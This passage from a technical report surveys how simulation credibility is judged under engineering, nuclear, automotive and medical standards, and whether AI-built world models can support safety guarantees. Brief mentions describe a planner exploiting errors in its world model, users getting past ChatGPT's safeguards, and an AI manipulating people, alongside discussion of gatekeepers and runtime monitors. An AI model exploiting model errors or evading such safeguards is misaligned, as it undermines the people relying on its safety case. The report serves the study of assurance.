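| Force at 10 mm of bending | −4.7% | 2.25 | −6.8% |

Every difference is under 5%, so the model passes the stricter threshold. But once the uncertainty is included, none of the four results rules out a model error above 5%. Bending strength is the yield force multiplied by 8 millimetres, so the ratios for strength and yield force should be equal. They differ because the paper gives the experimental uncertainty for strength as 4.50 newton-millimetres, although 8 times the uncertainty in the yield force is 12.3. With the larger figure, the ratio for strength would be 0.86 and the result would pass.

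The comparison was also not fully independent of the tests, since Park and Lee chose the friction between plate and rollers partly because it brought the model closest to the measurements. The friction values they tried gave forces at 10 mm from 9% below to 12% above the measured value, yet their uncertainty analysis held friction fixed. They also set the numerical uncertainty to zero, which probably matters less because refining the chosen mesh left the force on the rollers unchanged and altered the peak stress by only 0.57%.

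The conclusion about the holes may well be right, because it concerns the difference between two similar plates and much of the model's error probably affects both equally. But nobody tested the modified plate, and Park and Lee accept that an experiment would add useful evidence. They also aimed for the lowest available grade on the number and range of test conditions, because the standard bending test has only one condition. V&V 40 makes choices like these visible to a reviewer, but it can't guarantee that they are good.

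ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) uses a model of the metal tray in an artificial knee only to identify the worst-case size for fatigue testing. That size is then physically tested.

### NASA's levels and Sandia's maturity model

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current version of NASA-STD-7009, grew out of reforms that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It also starts with influence and consequence, and rates each on five levels. A model has "controlling" influence if it is the only information available, and "moderate" influence if it is balanced with other evidence. The most severe consequence is death, permanent disability or the loss of the mission.

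The two ratings place the model in a red, yellow or green box. A project in a red box is a clear candidate for following the whole standard. In a yellow box, managers and NASA's technical authority decide whether to follow it, and in a green box there is no pressing need. Even a model with moderate influence falls in a red box if a wrong decision could kill someone, while a controlling model is still in a green box if the consequence is negligible.

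NASA then grades the model and its results separately. The model assessment has five factors, including verification, validation and the quality of the data used to build the model. The results assessment has six, including input data, uncertainty and how closely the proposed use resembles earlier ones. Each factor has levels from 0 to 4. Crater's use on Columbia would have reached level 1 at best for similarity of use, because the foam was so much larger than anything in its tests.

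William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano developed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Mobility Engineering's *Model Maturity Assessment and Certification* lists its six elements as geometric fidelity, physics and material fidelity, code verification, solution verification, validation and uncertainty. Each element has levels from 0 to 3. The table compares the two scales where they overlap most.

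| Level | NASA, verification | NASA, validation | Sandia, code verification | Sandia, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Little testing; judgement only | Few or no comparisons with measurements |
| 1 | Informal checks | The concept and equations suit the stated problem | Routine software tests and some benchmarks | Accuracy measured, but not for directly relevant outputs |
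| 2 | Documented checks of all features; most important errors meet requirements | Some important outputs match a representative system | Observed order measured for some algorithms | Accuracy measured for some key outputs |
| 3 | Rigorous checks; all important errors meet requirements | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment | Observed order measured for all important algorithms | Accuracy measured for all important outputs in relevant conditions |
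| 4 | Reliable checks; all errors meet requirements | All outputs match the real system across its whole operating range | – | – |

NASA's higher levels require results that meet criteria the project has set, while Sandia National Laboratories' levels describe how thoroughly a team has done the work. Sandia's *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007) states that the method does not assess whether the predictions are accurate enough to meet the application's requirements. A team could reach level 3 for validation by carefully establishing that its model is 30% wrong, which would be useful to know but wouldn't justify using the model.

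Neither scale is meant to produce an overall score. NASA considers its factors largely independent and advises against combining or even comparing them. An average would hide weaknesses that a decision-maker needs to see. A model with level 4 for verification and level 0 for validation averages 2, as does a model with level 2 for both, but nobody has shown that the first matches reality. NASA also gives no partial credit within a factor, so a model that meets all but one of the conditions for level 3 stays at level 2. Oberkampf and his co-authors recommend that anyone who insists on combining Sandia's scores report the minimum and maximum along with the average.

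In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues call the method an expert elicitation tool. Teams set a target level for each element based on the intended use, and Sandia uses the gap between the target and achieved levels to help decide where to focus effort.

Learned models fit some of these scales better than others. The lowest level of Sandia's physics element covers models whose form is unknown or wholly empirical, and the highest requires physics-based models that need little calibration. A neural network trained only on recordings would stay at the lowest level however well it predicted. NASA's validation factor suits surrogates better because it allows comparison with a more detailed simulation in place of measurements, provided that the detailed simulation itself meets the conditions for the level claimed for the surrogate.

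### Computer codes in nuclear safety cases

Nuclear regulators have judged simulations in safety cases for decades, because nobody can test a full-size power reactor by breaking its main cooling pipe. In Britain, inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess an operator's safety case against the office's Safety Assessment Principles (2014 edition, revised in 2020). Eight of the principles concern the validity of data and models.

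The models should adequately represent the plant, and the calculation methods should represent the physical and chemical processes in it. The operator should show that the data are valid for the circumstances, manage codes and datasets under quality procedures, and document them well enough for someone else to review. It should also test how far the conclusions depend on the assumptions, data and methods. Over the life of the plant, the operator should keep collecting data to check the analysis, and should review and update it. The principles do not specify an acceptable error or a particular mesh, so an inspector has to judge what is adequate, and the operator has to show that the analysis meets that standard.

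The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out a more detailed, four-part process in Regulatory Guide 1.203 (2005). The guide covers "evaluation models", which include the computer program, the procedure for choosing its inputs and everything else needed to analyse an accident. Changing how analysts choose inputs therefore changes the model, even if the code stays the same.

1. Define what the model must do. The developers name the accident, the type of plant and the quantities that matter, and experts rank the physical processes by importance.
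2. Assemble the experiments. Some isolate a single process, and others reproduce a whole cooling system at reduced scale. The developers analyse how the difference in scale distorts the results.
3. Build the evaluation model.
4. Assess whether it is adequate, first by checking its component formulas and then by checking the whole system. The developers estimate its biases and uncertainties, and return to earlier steps if it falls short.

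How much of this a developer needs to do depends on how new the model is, how complex the accident is, how conservative the calculation is and how much the plant has changed.

NRC rules have long limited the temperature of the fuel's metal cladding during a major loss of coolant to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). To show that a reactor meets this limit, an operator can simulate the accident using either deliberately pessimistic assumptions or a realistic model together with its uncertainties. With a realistic model, the operator must show a high probability of staying below the limit, which analysts commonly interpret as 95% probability with 95% confidence.

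Analysts can use simple statistics to work out how many runs they need. They draw each uncertain input at random, run the model n times and take the highest temperature. The chance that all n runs fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^n. For n = 59 this is 4.8%, so the highest of 59 results is at least as high as the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. Adding more uncertain inputs does not increase the number of runs needed. But the guarantee covers only the distribution that the model and the chosen input ranges produce. If the model omits a process that heats the fuel, its temperatures will be too low however many times it is run, which is why the earlier steps take so much work.

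### Virtual tests of automated vehicles

The rules for automated driving are closer to the AI case, because the simulation tests a system that is largely learned. A manufacturer cannot drive enough real miles to meet every rare situation, so it needs virtual tests. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows virtual tests if the manufacturer shows that its "virtual toolchain" is credible. The toolchain includes the simulated roads, traffic, sensors and vehicle.

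The regulation treats credibility as a combination of capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer has to document the toolchain's assumptions and limits, the origin of its data and the experience of the people who built it. It also has to verify the code and the calculations, do a sensitivity analysis, and compare virtual tests with physical ones using measures and thresholds suited to the purpose. The approval authority audits this evidence and can call for physical tests of its own.

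This approach came from a UN vehicle-rules forum's guidelines, which borrow NASA's grid almost directly. A simulation's rating depends on the consequences for human safety and on its influence on the assessment of the vehicle, and the rating determines whether the simulation needs a full credibility assessment. The UN's regulation on driver assistance systems, in force since September 2024, includes similar requirements. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving systems and sent it for a vote in June.

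Passing such an assessment doesn't show that the simulated traffic contains the right situations. A toolchain may reproduce braking distances on a test track to within a few centimetres and still simulate pedestrians unrealistically. The comparison with physical tests has to cover the behaviour the safety claim depends on, but near-collisions with people are hard to test physically.

### Rules for machine-learned models

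The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two separate frameworks. One, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), applies to physics-based and mechanistic models of devices. It uses V&V 40 and, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, excludes standalone machine-learning models.

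In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. FDA guidance, draft or final, recommends an approach but does not bind companies. The draft closely follows V&V 40 and sets out seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan the credibility work, carry out the plan, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate.

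One of its examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. An AI model predicts which patients are at low risk, and those patients go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. A mistake could have serious consequences, and if the model alone decides, its influence is also high. The company can reduce that influence, and so the risk, by adding other evidence to the decision. It can also test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model or abandon that use. Adding evidence is often the easiest option, and it is available even when nobody can explain how the model works.

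The same reasoning has spread to other guidance on drug development. CMAC's *Conduct Risk Assessment (Model Risk)* advises considering influence and consequence together, citing the international guideline M15 and V&V 40.

NASA has gone further towards applying its ordinary rules to learned models. A NASA handbook (2026) states that machine-learned surrogates used for critical decisions need the same credibility and risk evaluations as other models. It describes the choice and preparation of data as perhaps the most important evidence. Where applicable, a team should show that it had enough data to fit every parameter to the necessary confidence, that the data included abnormal conditions, and that the model had not learned coincidental patterns. The data can also be too clean, leaving the model unable to handle noisy inputs from the real system.

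The demand about parameters may be hard to meet for large neural networks, which often have far more parameters than their data can determine individually, though they can still predict well. A more basic obstacle, according to the handbook, is that developers often release a model's weights without its training data, which may make evaluation difficult or impossible.

ASME has not yet published a standard for machine learning. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists a subcommittee on the subject, VVUQ 70, but the portfolio of standards that ASME (2026) issued in March contains no document from it. The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer of the NRC, has reviewed more than 30 analyses supporting reactor safety models and presented a credibility framework for machine-learned models in the conference session *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning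 Models*. Nuclear practice is therefore likely to influence whatever ASME publishes.

In the meantime, Jakeman and colleagues have offered 16 recommendations for machine learning in science. Several are familiar, such as checking the code on idealised problems and validating the model against requirements specific to its purpose. Others have no close equivalent in V&V 20, including documenting how developers processed their data and chose settings such as the size of the network. Jakeman and colleagues intend the list to start a discussion and do not claim that it is complete.

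### Intended use, review and version control

All these procedures tie approval to a stated use. Park and Lee's evidence applies to one family of titanium plates in one bending test, and the NRC's process begins with a particular accident in a particular type of plant. The stated use includes the other evidence considered alongside the simulation, so approval can lapse even if the model doesn't change. If a manufacturer validates a simulation as a supplement to bench tests and later drops the tests, the simulation's influence rises from medium to high and the old assessment no longer applies.

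Independent review becomes more important as the stakes rise. NASA's level 1 requires only an informal review by colleagues, while level 4 requires outside reviewers to reproduce the validation results. Reviewers can fairly easily reproduce a learned model's test score if the developer gives them access to the model, but checking that none of the test cases were in the training data is much harder without access to that data.

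Configuration control means recording which version of a model produced each result and assessing every change. The EU rules require manufacturers to keep the toolchain versions behind their approval data. The NRC's long-standing rule on loss of coolant goes further by defining a significant change. If corrections and changes to an evaluation model move the calculated peak cladding temperature by more than 50 °F in total, the operator has to report it within 30 days. The total adds the sizes of increases and decreases, so a 30 °F increase and a 30 °F decrease count as 60 °F. Retraining a neural network could slightly change almost every prediction, so an equivalent rule would need a chosen set of safety-relevant outputs and a limit on how far each may move.

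The clearest principle these frameworks share is that evidence should be in proportion to risk, but they rarely quantify how much is enough. V&V 40 and NASA's standard call for more work when the consequences are worse, but neither sets a target probability of error. Their scales also stop at a highest level. NASA's worst category already includes a single death, so accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill thousands fall into the same category unless a project adds more levels.

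## The part AI-built world models would play in a safety case

The standards in the previous section grade a simulation by how much a decision depends on it. Some proposals for making AI safe would depend almost entirely on a world model. One group of researchers wants to prove that an AI system behaves safely inside such a model. Another plan is to test vehicles and robots in a learned simulator instead of on a real road or factory floor.

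### Guaranteed safe AI

The fullest account of the first plan comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in very capable systems, because testers can always miss a failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The authors want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three components:

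- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification in the world model.

Without a world model, the verifier could only check how outputs relate to inputs. It could check that a driving system never turns the wheel by more than 30 degrees, but checking an outcome, such as whether the car ever hits a pedestrian, requires some description of pedestrians, brakes and wet roads. The AI system itself can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can still establish the bound.

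Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table adds what a reviewer could examine for each kind.

| Level | World model | What a reviewer could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | The system's own test results |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, compared with observations |
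| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Every stated assumption |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | The proof, and the data on starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The proof |

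A video predictor would be at level 1. A program written by a language model could reach level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty with such programs. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Even level 4 has a gap, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells as well as the laws of physics, and someone has to measure that state.

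### A safety argument that relies on a world model

One of the paper's examples is an automated car. Its world model would cover a set of driving scenarios, including other road users, the street layout and the weather. Experts would write parts of the model and machine learning would supply others. With an invented target, the safety case might run:

*Claim:* in daytime city driving, the car will hit a pedestrian at most once in ten million hours.

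1. "No contact with a pedestrian" is the right specification for this claim.
2. The verifier has proved that the car's controller never violates the specification in the world model.
3. *The world model is adequate.* In daytime city driving, real events stay within what the model allows, except with some small stated probability.
4. The car on the road runs the same controller that the verifier checked.
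5. If conditions leave the modelled range, a monitor notices and a backup controller brings the car to a safe stop.

A small program can check the proof, but no proof can establish that the world model represents real streets adequately.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the model predicts ten steps per second, or 36,000 per hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of driving safely for an hour is only 96.5%, however good the proof. To meet the target of one collision in ten million hours, ε would have to be about 3 in a trillion.

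Engineers could try to establish such a small ε by observation. If N independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so they would need to see the model make no errors in 30 million hours of driving. But 30 million hours without hitting a pedestrian would show directly that the collision rate is that low, without a model or a proof. The proof is therefore useful only if engineers can support the adequacy premise with less testing. They could, for example, reuse a validated model for many controllers or build in margins wide enough that most errors do no harm.

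### The objection that proofs concern only the model

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs apply to symbol systems, not to machines in the physical world. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

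Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, likes formal verification but would rather safety researchers spent the time analysing threats directly.

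In simulation terms, a proof can remove the numerical error f_h − f but not the modelling error f − y, so a formally verified program would not have corrected Sleipner's strength formula.

Dickson also thinks the greatest dangers are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a simulation would have to follow the some 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. This is a fair objection to one example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which calls for a model relating molecular structure to disease. It is less fair to another example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, because that requires a model of the machine and a list of pathogens but no simulation of the human body.

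Specialists in conventional safety engineering have doubts too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They would surround an AI component with simpler guards that engineers can assure by established methods. They acknowledge that this does not avoid the problem entirely, because a guard on a self-driving car, for example, also has to perceive other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning, and needs some model of the world to judge what is safe.

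### The replies

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, without speaking for the others. Ammann mainly argues that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, but it must be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature stays below 50, even though the model doesn't predict the exact value.

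For the car, such a model would allow a pedestrian to take any path up to some maximum speed, rather than predict which one they will take. The verifier would have to show that the car avoids the pedestrian on every such path. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because a precise model of a person would be hard to build and hard to understand.

Overapproximating what pedestrians might do makes the car more cautious. If the car needs two seconds to stop and pedestrians move at up to 3 metres per second, anyone within 6 metres of its path might step in front of it. Allowing for a sprinter at 10 metres per second extends this to 20 metres, and the car could hardly drive down a city street. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. That seems too strong for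 pedestrians, whose speed has a known limit. Another comment on the post asks how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, for an AI that might manipulate people. This is much harder, since there is no obvious limit to how persuasive a message can be.

An overapproximation also needs evidence that it is sound under the conditions in which it will be used. The engineers who called Crater conservative had no such evidence for large pieces of foam.

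Another reply is to use several world models and include the uncertainty about which is right in the guarantee. Suppose three models put the chance of a collision on a trip at 1 in a billion, 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, and the evidence supports weights of 90%, 9% and 1%. The weighted average is about 1 in a million, nearly all of it from the third model. If nobody can defend the weights, the cautious choice is the worst case, 1 in 10,000. Both methods assume that at least one of the models is adequate. If there is a 1% chance that none is, and nothing limits the risk in that case, the guarantee cannot put the chance of a collision below about 1%.

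Ammann adds that a model can leave out a lot of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann concedes that this simplification has no certified error bound. The example shows that a crude model can produce a capable robot, but a safety guarantee requires much more.

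The proposal includes runtime monitors to catch errors in the model. They compare its predictions with what happens and hand control to a backup system when the two diverge. The critic who found overapproximations laughable likes monitoring but calls it pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. That objection overlooks the monitor's purpose. The guarantee assumes that the model is adequate, and the monitor is there in case that assumption is false. It can help only if the discrepancy appears early enough for the backup to act before an accident.

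Developers can also limit each guarantee to a short period and renew it repeatedly. This makes the proof easier and gives prediction errors less time to grow, but it does not by itself reduce the risk over a whole journey, because the small risks from each period add up.

Dickson takes the proposal's advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero, but their definition also allows a bound such as "at most a 1% chance". The advocates also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They think that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate model of the world must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a safety case needs a model that covers every plan the AI might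 choose, in a form that people can audit.

Taken together, the replies show that an imperfect model can support a useful guarantee. They do not remove the need to validate the model.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a working version through a programme with £59 million of funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, described in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep an autonomous AI agent within agreed limits.

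One AI component would help people write the safety criteria and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. Another would search for proofs, and a training process would turn a powerful AI model into a neural network simple enough to verify formally. Teams of people would audit the mathematical models, which would serve as the "root of trust" for everything else. The programme had three strands: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would persuade countries to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

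In November 2025, ARIA announced in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would no longer invest in specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general AI had improved faster than expected. Ammann, now the programme's director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. The new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, cancels the machine-learning strand and moves its £18 million to the tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

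Neither reason concerns the objection about world models, but that objection applies less to the new priorities. Cybersecurity comes first, partly because of the growing threat from AI-assisted attacks. It also has a good precedent in seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by a test team on real systems, including a helicopter. The adequacy premise is easier to defend for software than for streets or people, because the program text and the processor's specification determine most of what happens. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

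Models of the climate, epidemics and the economy remain a later goal. Ammann writes that the programme may need to shift "the verification target from correctness to consistency" for these models. Consistency is a more realistic target, but it would support a much weaker safety claim. Consistency checks can expose contradictions between a model's parts, or between the model and the data, but they can't show which of several consistent models is right. The two groundwater models described earlier would both pass, although they disagree about when the waste reaches the river.

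Ammann also expects, much as the critics had said, that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

### Learned simulators as test tracks

A learned simulator can contribute to a safety case without a formal proof. A manufacturer runs its driving software through many simulated journeys, counts the failures and submits the result as evidence. If three million independent journeys produce no collisions, the collision rate in the simulator is below about one per million journeys, with 95% confidence. To apply that figure to real roads, the manufacturer still needs the premise that the simulator is adequate. It also needs the simulated journeys to include dangerous situations as often as real journeys do, or it must correct for the difference.

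Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI examined this use in a July 2026 policy brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) observe that AI policy has mostly dealt with what systems generate and what they may do. They argue that it must now also consider whether a learned environment is valid for its intended use, because every system tested in a flawed environment inherits the flaw.

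No known benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. VBench, an early test of video generators, measures visual quality and smoothness but not whether a scene obeys physical laws. Newer tests such as VideoPhy and PhyGenBench check physical common sense, and WorldArena also tests whether a model is useful for training and evaluating robots. But a model can score well despite poor physical reasoning, and leading models still fail to keep scenes physically consistent. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can explore, kept them coherent for only a few minutes when it came out in 2025.

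This conclusion comes from a review of existing benchmarks, not new experiments, but it agrees with the engineers' practice of validating a model for a particular quantity of interest, such as stopping distance on a wet road. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs, which sells world models, so the brief is unlikely to be biased against the technology.

A city buying a self-driving shuttle may also find that the most useful simulator belongs to the manufacturer, because only the manufacturer knows the details of its sensors and past failures. The city then depends on the same company to build the shuttle and to show that it is safe. Zhang and colleagues want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests, and want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist. A response in Stanford Law School's *World Models and the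 Validity of the Learned Environment* ties validation to the intended use, as V&V 40 does, and adds that a deployer should know where the simulator stops being reliable and who can halt the deployment.

### Models designed for assurance

Researchers at the University of York are trying to build a different kind of world model for safety work. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a safety case needs more than good predictions, because it has to cover what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose drivers slow down in fog and so have fewer serious crashes. A model trained on their journeys could correctly learn that fog goes with fewer serious crashes, then wrongly predict that fog is safe for an automated car that does not slow down. To avoid this mistake, the model has to separate the effect of the fog from the effect of drivers slowing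 down.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti et al., 2026) describes the York group's answer, the structural causal world model. It combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal links to represent the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including conditions inside the system. People can read the model, and machines can check it. In the fog example, explicit links would show how visibility and the driver's response affect speed and stopping distance, so an analyst could change one factor and trace the consequences.

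Zou and colleagues illustrate the method by identifying hazards and deriving safety requirements for automated driving. With a full expert audit, a model built this way would probably reach level 3 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. It could also include the conditions under which results from a learned simulator count as evidence. But an explicit causal link can still be wrong, and if an expert leaves out the effect of rain on a sensor, the model will omit a hazard even though it is clear and checkable.

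### Three claims about the model

Whether a safety case uses a world model for a proof or for tests, it has to establish three claims about that model.

1. The program computes the model correctly.
2. The model is faithful where the safety case uses it.
3. The model stays faithful under the system being judged.

Code and solution verification establish that a conventional simulation computes correctly. Proofs also depend on correct computation. Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof about a neural network is irrelevant if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. Correct computation is hardest to define for a network that learned only from recordings, because it has no written equations.

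Validation has to show that the model is faithful, meaning that its error in the quantity of interest is small enough for the claim, or reliably on the safe side, throughout the conditions the claim covers. For the automated car, this requires evidence about pedestrians in daytime city streets, which a good average score over many kinds of video would not provide.

The third claim is necessary because an AI system can change the conditions under which its model was accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they get used to them, so a traffic model built from earlier recordings would become less accurate as the cars spread. The system can also exploit the model's errors without anyone intending it. Unlike a wing in a flow simulation, a planner uses the model to choose what to do. If it compares thousands of actions and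 picks the one with the best predicted result, it will tend to favour actions whose results the model overestimates.

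## Whether a learned model has anything like a mesh to refine

A mesh study works because an analyst can reduce the spacing h without altering the equations, theory predicts how fast the error should shrink, and the limit at zero spacing is the exact solution f. A learned model has several settings that look similar: its output resolution, its time step, and its size together with the amount of training data. Researchers have tried refining each, with mixed results.

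### Output resolution

Convolutional networks, the kind long used on images, are tied to the grid they were trained on. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DyMixOp*, note that their accuracy usually drops sharply when the mesh changes. Researchers developed neural operators to avoid this. A neural operator learns a mapping from one function to another, for example from the permeability of the ground at every point to the water pressure at every point. Each layer calculates

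output(x) = σ( ∫ k(x, s) v(s) ds + b(x) ),

where v is the input to the layer, k and b are learned functions and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The computer replaces the integral with a sum over whatever grid points it has, so the same k works with 100 points or 10,000. The best-known version, the Fourier neural operator, splits its input into waves, multiplies the longest ones by learned numbers, discards the shortest and adds the rest back together. A parallel step that acts on each point separately keeps some of the fine detail.

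Neural operators are often discretisation invariant, meaning that as an analyst refines the grid of input values, the output approaches what the network would return for the continuous input. This resembles convergence in a simulation, but the limit is only the network's own output, which may be wrong. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, also point out that the property concerns the input grid and provides no assurance about outputs at points where the network had no training data.

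Many papers nevertheless report "zero-shot super-resolution", in which a neural operator trained on a coarse grid makes accurate predictions on a finer one with no further training. If this worked in general, engineers could train on coarse simulations, which take less compute, and then refine the output much as they refine a mesh.

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues tested the idea on Fourier neural operators in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (2025) and found aliasing, in which short waves appear as longer ones. A grid with 10 points per metre can represent waves of up to 5 cycles per metre. A wave with 7 cycles per metre takes the same values at those points as one with 3 cycles per metre, so the grid values alone cannot distinguish them.

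A finer grid has more points, and its data contain shorter waves. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested these two effects separately. They filtered the data so that every grid contained the same waves, trained a network on Darcy flow (seepage through porous ground) with 16 points per side, and tested it with up to 128. The error rose sharply in short waves that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. When they instead kept the grid at 128 points per side and changed which waves the data contained, the networks also failed.

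When both changed together, the loss (the average prediction error) varied across test resolutions by a factor of 10 for the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow and by a factor of 2 for Burgers' equation. For Darcy flow the reported factor is 1, which presumably means the average hardly changed, although a network trained at resolution 16 produced visible stripes in its predictions at 128. In the Navier-Stokes rollouts, the false short waves also built up over successive time steps. The networks generally did best at the resolution they were trained on, whereas a sound simulation should improve on a finer mesh.

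Two proposed fixes did not help. One adds a training penalty whenever the network's output violates the governing equations. Networks always did better without the penalty, and smaller penalties gave better results than larger ones. The other fix restricts the network to a fixed range of waves. This can prevent aliasing, but the network then cannot predict detail finer than its training data contained, and predicting that detail was the reason for using a finer grid.

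### A theorem about finer grids

Subedi and Tewari proved that no learning method can avoid the problem in every case. In their example, the true operator takes a function v on the interval from 0 to 1 and returns

G(v)(y) = s(y) × ∫ x v(x) dx,

where s(y) is either +1 or −1, decided by a separate coin toss for each grid point y. The learner sees outputs at N₁ evenly spaced points. A single example reveals the sign at every one of them, after which the learner can predict those points perfectly. But if someone then asks for outputs on a grid m times finer, the learner knows nothing about the signs at the new points. For inputs that lie between a and 1, every learning method has some pattern of signs for which its mean squared error is at least

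(a²/4)(1 − 1/m),

however many training examples it receives.

The proof averages over the coin tosses. The integral is at least a/2, so the right answer at a new point is at least that far from zero, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The best available guess is therefore zero, with an expected squared error of at least a²/4. New points make up a fraction 1 − 1/m of the finer grid, which gives the other factor. (The published theorem only requires the magnitude of v to stay above a, but the proof needs v itself to do so. An input that changed sign could make the integral zero, and then zero would be the right answer everywhere.)

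Suppose the input is 1 across the whole interval. Then a = 1 and every output is +0.5 or −0.5. Doubling the number of grid points gives a mean squared error of at least 0.125, and quadrupling it gives at least 0.1875. The root-mean-square errors are therefore at least 71% and 87% of the output size, compared with zero on the training grid.

Subedi and Tewari also trained a Fourier neural operator on an example of this kind. Its relative error was 0.7% on the 128-point training grid, 96% on 256 points and 123% on 512. The error on the finer grids would have been lower if the operator had returned zero at every point they added.

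No physical field flips its sign at random from one point to the next, so this is a worst case. But Subedi and Tewari found a milder version of the same failure in the inviscid Burgers equation, a fluid model with shocks. The error rose from 5.8% on the 128-point training grid to 16% on 256 points and 20% on 512, and was largest near the shock.

Refinement does work if the outputs are smooth enough. The condition is Hölder continuity: the values at two points a distance r apart may differ by at most c r^α, for some constant c and an exponent α between 0 and 1. If both the true outputs and the network's outputs satisfy it, then on uniform grids in d dimensions

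error on the finer grid ≤ 2 × (error on the training grid) + 8c² d^α / N₁^(2α),

where N₁ is now the number of training points in each direction and both errors are mean squares. In one dimension with c = 1, α = 1 and 128 training points, the last term is about 0.0005, or 0.022 as a root mean square. Doubling the number of training points cuts the term to a quarter.

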